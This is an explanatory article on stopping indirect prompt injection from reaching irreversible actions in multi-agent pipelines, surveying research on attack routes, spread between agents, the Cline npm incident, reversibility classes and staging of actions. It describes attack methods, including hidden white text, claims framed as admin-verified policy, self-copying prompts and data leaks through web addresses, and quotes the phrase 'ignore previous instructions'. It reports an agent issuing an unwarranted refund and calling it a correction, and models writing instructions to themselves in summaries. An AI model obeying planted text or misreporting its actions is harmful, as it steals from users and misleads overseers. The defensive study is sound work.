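# Stopping injected instructions from reaching irreversible actions in multi-stage AI pipelines

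## Pipelines, injected instructions and review checkpoints

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's aims instead of those of its user or developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places that text in material the system reads while working, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. The usual harm is a wrong answer if the system only answers questions, but a system connected to a payment service, a mailbox or a database can be made to transfer money or delete a folder.

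Systems of the second sort are often pipelines, in which several model calls, agents or programs work in sequence, each using what earlier ones produced. (An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, letting it choose and use tools until a task is finished.) The stage that reads the attacker's text may be unable to do damage, while the stage that can do damage may never receive that text in its original form. Developers can add checkpoints, where a program, a model or a person must give approval before the pipeline continues. Checkpoints matter most before an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects the system cannot fully undo with the authority and records it has.

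### A refund pipeline

An online shop might handle refund requests in five stages. The first reads a customer's email, opens the attachments and looks up the order. The second summarizes this in a case note of a few lines. The third compares the note with the shop's refund policy and decides whether to pay, and how much. The fourth issues the payment. The fifth writes to the customer and adds a line to the manager's daily report.

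A handoff is the passing of a message, file, memory entry or tool result from one stage to another. The case note is a handoff, and limiting it to an order number, an amount and one of five reason codes leaves far less room for injected instructions than free text does. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends fixed fields between stages because injections often rely on free text being passed to later stages. The guide says that fixed fields greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it.

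Tools are functions outside the model, such as a search of the order database or a payment service. The model cannot run them itself. It writes a tool call, with the tool's name and the values to use (refund order 20417, £38.00, to the original card), and the surrounding program carries it out. Until then, the call is a pending action, meaning a fully specified tool call or message that has not yet taken effect. Every tool call is pending before it runs, so there is always a point at which it can be checked.

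Memory is a store of notes kept between runs. If the second stage saves a note about a customer on Monday, the third may read it on Friday, when the email it came from is no longer in the input. The stages also differ in whether the shop can undo their actions. It can reread an email without consequence, but it may never recover money sent to a stranger's account.

### Why planted text can work as an instruction

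Each model call in the pipeline receives the developer's instructions, the refund policy and the customer's words as one sequence of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that this process does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

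David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave slots for the form's contents. The database engine never interprets whatever fills a slot as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark external material as data or scan for suspicious passages, but David C argues that these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into misusing.

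That argument is about guarantees, so a well-trained model might still resist nearly every attack in practice. Only measurement can show how many get through. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise describes a problem that can't be solved once and for all.

Suppose the customer's email contains a line of white text on a white background, addressed to the assistant, saying that the fraud team has approved a £900 refund to a new account. The summarising stage might drop the line. It might also write "fraud team has approved £900" in the case note, in which case the deciding stage would receive the claim from another part of its own system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) observes that agents cannot reliably tell injected instructions from legitimate messages between agents when both arrive through the same text channel.

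Indirect injection differs from a malicious request by the user, meaning the person or firm whose task the pipeline is supposed to carry out (here, the shop). If a dishonest employee orders a refund to her own card, the pipeline does what its user asked, and the remedy is to have rules about who may order what. In an indirect attack, the user is honest and may have typed nothing, so a check can test whether the pending action serves the user's task. This check doesn't help against the employee, because her request is the task. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of checks on pending actions, does not cover directly malicious requests.

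The shop's customer is an awkward case because he is entitled to ask for money, and if he lies about a lost parcel, that is fraud of a kind human clerks also face. His email becomes an injection when its text takes the place of something the shop should determine itself, such as whether an approval exists. The line between fraud and injection is not always sharp, and an attack need not contain a command. In one run that Liu and colleagues recorded, a false statement about an earlier payment was enough to produce an extra refund.

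### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model sets out the assumptions a defence makes about what an attacker can do. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only plant content. The content may enter through existing or attacker-created files, memory, tool results, tool descriptions, or "skills", which are packaged instructions an agent loads for a type of task. In the refund pipeline, it could enter through the email, its attachments or a free-text field in the payment processor's reply. The attacker may know the workflow well and may test and revise the text on a similar system until it works, but cannot change it once the real run begins.

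The attacker cannot alter the model, the tools, the permissions or the record of events, and cannot call a tool directly. Any harm must therefore come through an action that the system proposes. The thief, for example, never has the shop's payment credentials and so has to get the fourth stage to write the call. A check on every pending action that would have an effect therefore covers every route to harm, wherever the planted text came in.

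Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect: changing another system or sending information to another party, altering something that remains after the run, and delivering a result. The potential effect matters, not the tool's name. Fetching a web page is normally harmless reading, but if the address contains a customer's card number, the fetch sends that number to whoever runs the site.

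Permissions limit the damage an injected instruction can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A payment tool that rejects any sum above the order's original price would stop the £900 refund on a £38 order, even if the model requested it.

The weakest assumption in Liu and colleagues' threat model is that the check itself can be trusted. When the check is a language model, it also reads the attacker's text, which could be tailored to it. They acknowledge that such text might make the check miss an attack or block an action wrongly, but they measured neither. The threat model also excludes stolen passwords and tampered payment servers, which are problems for ordinary computer security.

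### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the broadest count so far of injected instructions on web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight pages in a million) across 285 hosts.

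Site operators had placed about four in five of these on their own sites, and most were not attempts at theft. A larger set of 15,387 adds those found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The biggest group in that set told the system reading them to produce garbage, and several thousand more were meant to keep AI systems from reusing content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data, while 157 carried commands such as one to delete database tables. Customer-support agents, which include the refund pipeline, were the main targets of both small groups.

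Khodayari and colleagues found that few of the injections worked in 5,200 trials across 13 models, each asked to summarise a web page. Compliance peaked at 8 per cent, among smaller models given plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure, which suggests that reducing pages to bare text in a reading stage removes a useful cue. Summarising tests are weak evidence of how models would handle payments, and a search for known phrases misses attacks worded as ordinary facts. A crawl of the public web also does not reach private mailboxes, where an attacker who had studied one particular shop would plant the text.

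Malicious injections are still rare but increasing. Google repeated its own scan on successive editions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that they had risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were still crude. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler has already found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

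Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, although it would fall outside the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to block such attacks. It may also be that few serious attackers have tried yet.

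### Where a checkpoint can stand

According to Coker, OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's own resistance to injected instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. A checkpoint can go where content enters the pipeline, at a handoff between stages, or just before an action takes effect.

A check at the entrance can examine the attacker's original wording, but not the action that wording will lead to. In the refund example, it might catch the white text, but it would have less evidence of an attack if the email said in an ordinary sentence that an earlier refund had failed. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tests a defence that applies one decision rule at six points in a pipeline. On two open models, the gate at the entrance provided most of the protection against direct prompt injection, but reworded attacks succeeded about as often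 as before. Each result comes from only 30 runs.

A check at a handoff can compare a stage's output with what that stage should produce, but it cannot tell a false statement from a true one if both have the right form. For example, it would stop a case note that contains a bank account number where none belongs, but it might pass a note that falsely says "Approved by fraud team" unless it can consult the fraud team's own records.

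A check just before an action has the exact recipient, amount and content, but these details don't show whether they came from the user's task or an attacker's text. The check also needs the history of the run to determine that. The decisive passage may be many steps back, and a model may have since paraphrased it. Liu and colleagues argue for checking just before the action because a review of the finished run, though it would have the most evidence, may come after the money has gone.

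### Measuring a check

Three figures describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of attack-driven actions that the check blocks, and the rest are misses. The false-block rate is the share of non-attack actions that it blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal.

In a made-up example, the shop tests a check on 1,000 refund cases, each ending in one pending payment, and plants an injection in 100 of them. In 40 of those 100 cases, the models ignore the injection and propose the correct payment. In the other 60, the injection changes the payment to benefit the attacker.

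| Pending payments | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by an attack | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Not driven by an attack | 47 | 893 | 940 |

Recall is 51 out of 60, or 85 per cent, and the false-block rate is 47 out of 940, or 5 per cent. Of the 100 attempts, 60 produced the payment the attacker wanted, so the check reduces the attack success rate from 60 per cent to 9 per cent.

Recall cannot be converted directly into an attack success rate, because the success rate also depends on the models' own resistance. An organization could lower the attack success rate by changing models while recall stayed the same. Real attacks also tend to involve more than one action, so a check that misses one may still catch another. The 479 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected contain 1,140 actions that a check ought to block, an average of more than two per attack. Because they kept only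 successful attacks, their collection can be used to measure recall but not to estimate how often attacks succeed.

A block counts as false if no injection caused the blocked action, even if the action was wrong for another reason. For example, if the check stops a payment that breaks the shop's refund policy but wasn't caused by an injection, that counts against the check as a false block.

Both rates also leave out how rare attacks are. If the same check ran on 100,000 refunds, still with 100 planted injections among them, recall would remain 85 per cent and the false-block rate 5 per cent, but the check would stop 4,997 ordinary payments along with the 51 that an attacker steered. Anyone reviewing the blocked payments would go through about 98 ordinary ones for each attack.

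## How an injected instruction passes from stage to stage

### A false note and a third refund

Liu and colleagues recorded the extra refund in a test where an agent reconciled an online shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. Without an attack, the agent issued two legitimate refunds and flagged another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, the researchers added a note to the payment tool's reply to the first refund. The note looked like a reconciliation summary and falsely claimed that the earlier refund on the flagged order had bounced and never reached the customer.

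The agent checked the note before acting on it. It compared the order, amount and payee with the shop's genuine records and found no reason to stop. The attacker's false claim was that the money had never arrived. The shop's payment record still listed the order as refunded, but a bounced refund would leave such an entry too. The agent wrote in a message of its own that the order was unpaid, then issued a third refund, of $3,612.59. Its final report, otherwise complete, listed this refund as a correction.

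Issuing refunds that were due was already part of the agent's task, so the note did not need to order a payment. Liu and colleagues distinguish between taking a value from a source and using that source to determine what to do. The agent could properly copy a refund amount from a payment tool's reply, but the reply was not a valid basis for deciding whether the shop owed the customer money.

The payment came three causal steps after the note appeared. By then the agent had restated the claim in its own words, so a scan of the agent's latest message for the attacker's wording could find nothing.

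OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a plausible story persuades someone to do something they shouldn't. Screening incoming text for such attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One of the post's examples is a customer who claims that a refund never went through. Another is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025, which worked in half of the tests. It read like a routine staffing follow-up and said the assistant had full authorization to process employee data.

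### Building the 479 attacks

The refund case is one of 479 attacks on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu and colleagues first had each agent complete 320 ordinary tasks in eight settings, including order handling, email, code review and finance, with tools that acted only on simulated data. A language model then read the record of one task and designed an attack for it, specifying what text to plant, where to plant it and what harm it should cause. Another model call rejected designs that the assumed attacker could not carry out.

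The researchers' program planted the text in a fresh copy of the task's files, and the agent ran the task again, choosing its own actions. A model then judged whether the intended harm had occurred and whether the planted text had caused it. If an attack failed, a diagnosis of the failure was used to design the next one, with at most three attempts on Claude Code and two on Codex.

The process found a working attack for 505 of the 837 combinations of task, harm and entry point it covered for Claude Code, and for 765 of the 1,016 it covered for Codex. A program selected 256 for each agent, at most one per task. Human reviewers then removed 33 because the evidence of harm, or of more than one step, was inadequate.

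An attack counted only if it passed through at least two causally connected steps, each of which took in, passed on or acted on the attacker's influence. Of the 479 attacks, 62 (12.9 per cent) had two steps, 237 (49.5 per cent) had three and 180 (37.6 per cent) had four or more. The agent also had to continue its task. In 387 cases it delivered all the work its user had requested, so no unfinished work would make the user suspicious.

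These proportions partly reflect how the researchers chose the attacks. They excluded single-step attacks, and the selection program ranked attacks partly by their number of steps. The 505 successes out of 837 are not an attack success rate, because some combinations got more attempts than others and later designs drew on earlier failures. The researchers also did not repeat each successful attack to see how often it would work.

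The collection shows that such attacks are feasible across a wide range of office and programming work. For each of the 320 tasks, at least one attack worked on each agent. Because the attacker can rehearse, a model that resists the first attempt may still fail against a later one.

### Routes between stages

In the attacks Liu and colleagues collected, the planted text's influence travelled through written documents, tool calls, workspace files, memory and delegated work. Each route changes what a later stage can find out about where the text came from.

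A summary that keeps a planted claim usually omits the wording, layout and source that might have looked suspicious. Agents on long tasks also summarize their own history when it nears the model's context limit, which is called compaction, and later model calls work from that summary. Willison (2026) describes a report from OpenAI that some of its models wrote instructions to themselves in these summaries during training. No attacker was involved, but an attacker's instruction could reach later calls the same way.

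Files and memory can carry text from one run to another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between text in a stored email or document, which has no effect until a search retrieves it, and text in an assistant's long-term memory, which the program adds to every later conversation. In the refund pipeline, a search might retrieve a customer's old email only in a case about the same order. A false rule saved to general memory ("refunds under £1,000 need no approval") could affect every later case.

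An agent may also write instructions that delegate part of its work to another agent. If a planted claim has influenced those instructions, the second agent receives the claim as part of its assignment, where the user's request would normally be. The first agent then receives the result as completed work.

Messages between agents are similar, except that the sender and receiver may belong to different companies. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records a case in which a Morse code post on X led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000 out of a wallet.

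*Beyond Single-Model Injection* compares success rates for several of these routes. The researchers built a system of six agents to analyse company filings. An orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results, while the other five handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers ran each of 14 kinds of attack 50 times and counted a success when an agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents had instructions to refuse unauthorized requests, but the system did not yet have the additional defences that the researchers tested later.

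| Where the attack acted | Kinds of attack | Success rate | Range across kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 16–22% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 38–48% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 26–36% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the others | 3 | 28% | 24–32% |

Planting instructions in a retrieved document had the highest success rate, at 48 per cent. The rate for messages between agents applies only when one agent is already producing text that serves the attacker, so it describes a single handoff, not the whole path from an outside document to a final action.

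For each kind of attack, the table gives the highest rate among the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Newer models might resist more of these attempts, but the researchers used a fixed set of 50 texts for each kind, and an attacker who kept revising the text might do better. The figures are more useful for comparing routes than for predicting how often an attack on a current system would succeed.

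### How far a false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how a single false statement spread through six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, placed in the first agent's instructions. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output repeated or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even where one agent's role was to review the others' work.

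An outside attacker normally cannot write to an agent's own instructions, so this experiment measured how errors spread once they were inside. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether they affected the finished work. Bare claims almost never did, except in one combination of framework and task, where 46.7 per cent succeeded. When the researchers presented similar claims as company policy or as verified by an administrator, 85 to 100 per cent succeeded in five of the six frameworks, and 32 to 52 per cent succeeded in the sixth, CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix had a similar effect.

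The point of entry also mattered in LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks where a central agent directs the others. A false claim that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker agent reached 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a simple model. Suppose an agent reads messages from *k* agents that have already adopted a claim, and each has a probability β of passing it on in a given round. The chance that the agent adopts the claim in that round is

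1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For systems in which agents broadcast to one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37, so the chance of adoption would be 37 per cent with one source and 75 per cent with three. The formula treats the sources as independent, but three agents may be repeating the same planted note, so their agreement may add no evidence that the claim is true.

The model also includes δ, the probability that an agent drops a claim it has adopted. The estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025 per round, which means that the agents rarely corrected themselves. A claim grows from a small start when βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which agents read from which. (It is a measure of how strongly messages feed back through the system.)

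In a pipeline that runs strictly one way, ρ is zero because nothing returns to an earlier stage, but a claim can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for chains of agents. At that rate, a claim that entered the first stage of the five-stage refund pipeline would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting through all four handoffs in a single pass. That estimate comes from the notice placed in an agent's instructions, so text in a customer's email might spread less easily.

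### Spread between separate assistants

Planted text can also travel between assistants that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants whose users exchange files. One assistant reads a planted file and saves the attacker's instructions to memory. It later includes them in a new file for its user, and another person's assistant reads that file. Each assistant reached this way counts as one more hop.

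Assistants tend to paraphrase or omit parts of the instructions, so the attack weakens as it spreads. To get around this, the researchers designed their main attack to make each assistant send new files to an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. Assistants then had to retain only the attacker's aim and the instruction to use the service. The attack requires internet access and permission to send files out. OpenClaw, the assistant program in the tests, allows connections to public sites by default.

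The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 assistants. Every run began with one planted file.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's aim | Runs reaching two hops | Runs reaching four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

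An assistant that read a file containing the attack usually stored the attacker's aim. The rate ranged from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attack spread more slowly than these rates suggest because only 18 to 55 per cent of reads by uninfected assistants were of such a file. In one run of a larger simulation with 30 assistants, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the assistant could read the file again.

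The researchers adjusted the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about one run in five reached a second hop. Success with GPT-5.6 Luna had been similarly low at a comparable point in development, so the Grok 4.6 result is weak evidence that the model is immune.

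### From self-copying prompts to the "kill chain"

The first attacks in Brodt and colleagues' history, from 2023, went almost directly from planted text to harm. For example, a web page could make Bing Chat reveal a user's data. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a prompt that made email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, which other assistants stored and later retrieved. In October 2024, a demonstration called Prompt Infection showed that a prompt could also copy itself from agent to agent within one system.

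By January 2026, Brodt and colleagues thought that "prompt injection" had become too narrow a name for such attacks. They proposed "promptware", meaning prompts that function as malware, and divided an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access, when planted text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation, when the text overcomes the model's safety training or other restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance, when it gets the model to find out which tools and data are available.
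4. Persistence, when it remains in memory or stored files.
5. Command and control, when the attacker sends new instructions from outside.
6. Lateral movement, when it spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. Action on the objective, such as stealing data or transferring money.

An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and report in their abstract that at least 21 crossed four or more stages, but in their introduction they say 15 or more. In the stages they list for each case, 22 cases have four or more.

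An attack can cross four of these stages without passing through four stages of a pipeline, because initial access and privilege escalation can happen in one model call. Of the 36 cases, 33 include both and a final action. Lateral movement, which 11 cases include, is closer to what happens at a handoff. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the increase in complexity since 2023 partly reflects what researchers chose to try.

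### The Cline release

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding assistant, on npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) connects the release to an agent the company had set up two months earlier to sort reports on GitHub, which hosts its code. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

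The agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but its workflow shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with a program that published new versions each night. An instruction in a report's title could make the agent run commands that placed altered files in the cache. When the nightly program loaded those files, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing credentials.

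Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline did not act until he made it public on February 9. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the release.

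Cline has explained how an attacker could have obtained the credential but has not traced what the actual attacker did. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the use of the cache as suspected, and Khan says he tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. Cline has since stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also plans to limit any future agents of this kind to reading, without letting them run commands.

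## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and holding back the rest

After about eight hours, nobody could download the altered version of Cline, but the machines that had installed it still had OpenClaw. Checking every action beforehand could prevent such damage but would delay a lot of harmless work. A pipeline can instead immediately run any action it could fully undo and hold back the rest until they pass a check. Someone then has to work out which of each tool's actions the system can undo.

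### What an undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a complete record of that state, from a version history or a copy made before the action. It must already have the authority to write the old state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might satisfy only the first condition.

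The third condition makes disclosure irreversible. If an agent posts a customer list on a public page, deleting it a minute later restores the page, but anyone who read the list still knows what was on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. If a change merely triggers a notification as a side effect, they judge the change by whether the system can reverse it. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

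When the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, compensation may still help. This means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking and paying the fee. Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be compensated for. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) says it can, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of a mistaken notification. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) counts sending an email as irreversible.

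These researchers disagree partly because they have different problems in mind. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working, and a correction may be all such a user needs. A correction would not help a shop whose agent had emailed a customer's bank details to a thief.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below come from tools they tested for Git, which records versions of files, and SQLite, a database program.

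| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Show the changes waiting to go into the next Git version | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Save a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
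| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clear the list of changes waiting to go into the next Git version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Run any command that changes a database | Never act without authorization |

In this classification, "irreversible" applies only to R4, although R2 and R3 actions also have effects that the system cannot fully undo by itself. R3 includes changes to access rights and credentials.

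The classes do not measure how much harm an action could do. In the refund pipeline, the routine reply to the customer would be R4 because it sends text to an outsider, while a compensable mistake elsewhere might cost the shop far more. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present the classes as an addition to permissions and spending limits, which a pipeline would still need.

The same tool can be harmless or harmful, depending on its arguments (the values in the call). Each tool therefore starts in the class of its broadest possible effect, and rules lower the class for particular arguments. For example, an edit that only previews a change can get a lower class than one that saves it. The program tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the call keeps the tool's original class.

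A rule of this kind has to recognize a specific safe form, because checking for dangerous words isn't enough. A database command that starts with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call functions that do more than read. An AI model that helped the researchers rate tools suggested R0 for one that searches a web page, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

Calls to unknown tools get R4, unless the tool's maker is trusted and has described its effects in a standard form. An attacker therefore gains nothing by steering an agent towards a tool that nobody has classified.

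An organization can also move an action into R1 by saving the earlier state first. The program must confirm that the copy exists before it makes the call, and if saving fails, the action returns to its original class. Waghmare and Sufi do not allow this for disclosures, because a backup cannot take back information an outsider has read.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in between.

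MCP lets a toolmaker mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. The researchers converted these marks into classes and compared them with their own labels for the 481 tools whose marks they could verify. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. In 85 of those cases the marks gave the stricter class, but ten tools that the researchers had labeled R4 were marked read-only. Using the marks instead of the labels to decide which tools need approval would have dropped 20 tools and added 41. Some of the difference is unavoidable because the marks can't express compensation and so never produce R2.

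These figures measure disagreement with the researchers' labels, which may themselves be wrong. AI tools helped draft the labels. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving batches of ratings an AI model had proposed. He gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so it overstates disagreement across the whole list.

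Sufi's ratings matched the labels for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but for only one of 31 in R1. He rated the other 30 as R2 or above. The differences partly reflect assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. They matter for a checkpoint because R1 is the highest class that runs without approval, so an action wrongly placed there gets no check.

### Replaying recorded attacks

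Waghmare and Sufi also looked at where the classes would have paused an agent in 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which tests agents in customer service. Of these runs, 949 contained an injection and 1,209 did not.

The test compared two simple rules with a "session guard", which requires approval for R2 to R4 actions and keeps track of the run. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. The list was empty in this test.

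| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web fetches as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught the 11 extra attack actions because it treated web fetches as possible disclosures, as a web address can carry private data. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reads, the guard did no better than asking before every change. The stricter treatment added 13 pauses in ordinary work, which seems worthwhile. All 11 actions came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, though, so the gain might be smaller in a pipeline that seldom uses the web.

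The guard's result of 29 out of 29 does not mean it would stop every attack. The injection achieved its goal in 47 of the 949 runs, and the researchers could tie that success to a particular action in only 29. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, and a newer model might propose different actions. The researchers also had to assign the benchmarks' 106 functions to the classes by hand.

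The guard paused these actions because of what they could do, not because it recognized any of them as attacks. For the same reason, it paused about 22 per cent of the 8,761 calls in the ordinary runs, or 1.6 calls per run. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. Someone would still have to tell the attacks from the ordinary calls, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without looking.

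### When undoing destroys something else

An undo command can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a private text file, then simulated a colleague editing it too. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A method that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit left the file unchanged. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged.

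Git and SQLite showed the same problem. The standard command for undoing a Git commit (a saved version) worked in the ordinary case, but if a colleague had since added another commit, it removed that newer commit and left the agent's in place. During a merge of two versions, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. In SQLite, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a comparison with that state would have shown a perfect recovery.

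Some actions can also be undone even though their class suggests otherwise. The tool for changing a database is classed as R4, and its changes take effect before it returns, so a later rollback command did nothing. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could reverse the change as long as nobody had altered the same row since.

These were small tests of particular claims, with no simultaneous edits, and they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. Yang and colleagues ran a broader test of TaskVM, their system for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. Two other agent designs had no undo function and restored it in none. When a user asks to go back to an earlier point, TaskVM first lists the effects it cannot compensate for.

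### Preparing, holding and releasing an action

Staging means preparing an action but withholding its effect until a check has passed. In the refund pipeline, it would work like this:

1. The fourth stage writes the complete payment call, with the order, payee and amount.
2. The surrounding program stores the call without contacting the payment service, and tells the agent that the payment is queued.
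3. A program, a model or a person checks the stored call.
4. If it passes, the program sends the call exactly as stored. If it fails, the program discards it, and there is nothing to undo because no money has moved.

The call must not change between the third step and the fourth, or an attacker could have a harmless payment approved and then replace the payee. Staging also has to cover every way the action can take effect. Metere classes a write as reversible only if it passes through a buffer from which the program can complete it or roll it back, so a write that bypasses the buffer counts as irreversible, whatever the tool is called.

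*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups of actions that belong together. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The Atomix program makes the reservations immediately, because the agent can cancel them (although the hotel may charge a fee), but it holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the program cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

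Before releasing anything, Atomix "seals" the group so the agent can't add more actions or sources. If a tool tries to add one late, Atomix cancels the whole group. It also waits for earlier work on the same records to finish, and cancels the group if information the agent relied on has changed. Developers can add their own check at this point.

Even when the staging works, it has two limits. Outsiders can see the reservations before the group has passed its check, so only the held actions are fully protected. Atomix must also release irreversible actions one at a time. If a group contains two and the second fails, the first remains in effect, and the program can only record what was released.

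### An email that should not go out

Mohammadi and colleagues tested staging with a workflow that included an email to a real mail receiver. In each trial, something happened that should have stopped the email, and they counted how often it arrived anyway. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for stopping.

They compared Atomix with two common ways of recovering from errors: compensation, and restoring a saved state of the workflow and running it again from there. They also ran Atomix with the email wrongly classified, so that the hold never applied.

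| Reason to stop the email | Atomix | Compensation | Restoring a saved state | Atomix, email misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The agent chose a different plan | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Information it relied on had changed | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A check rejected the email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
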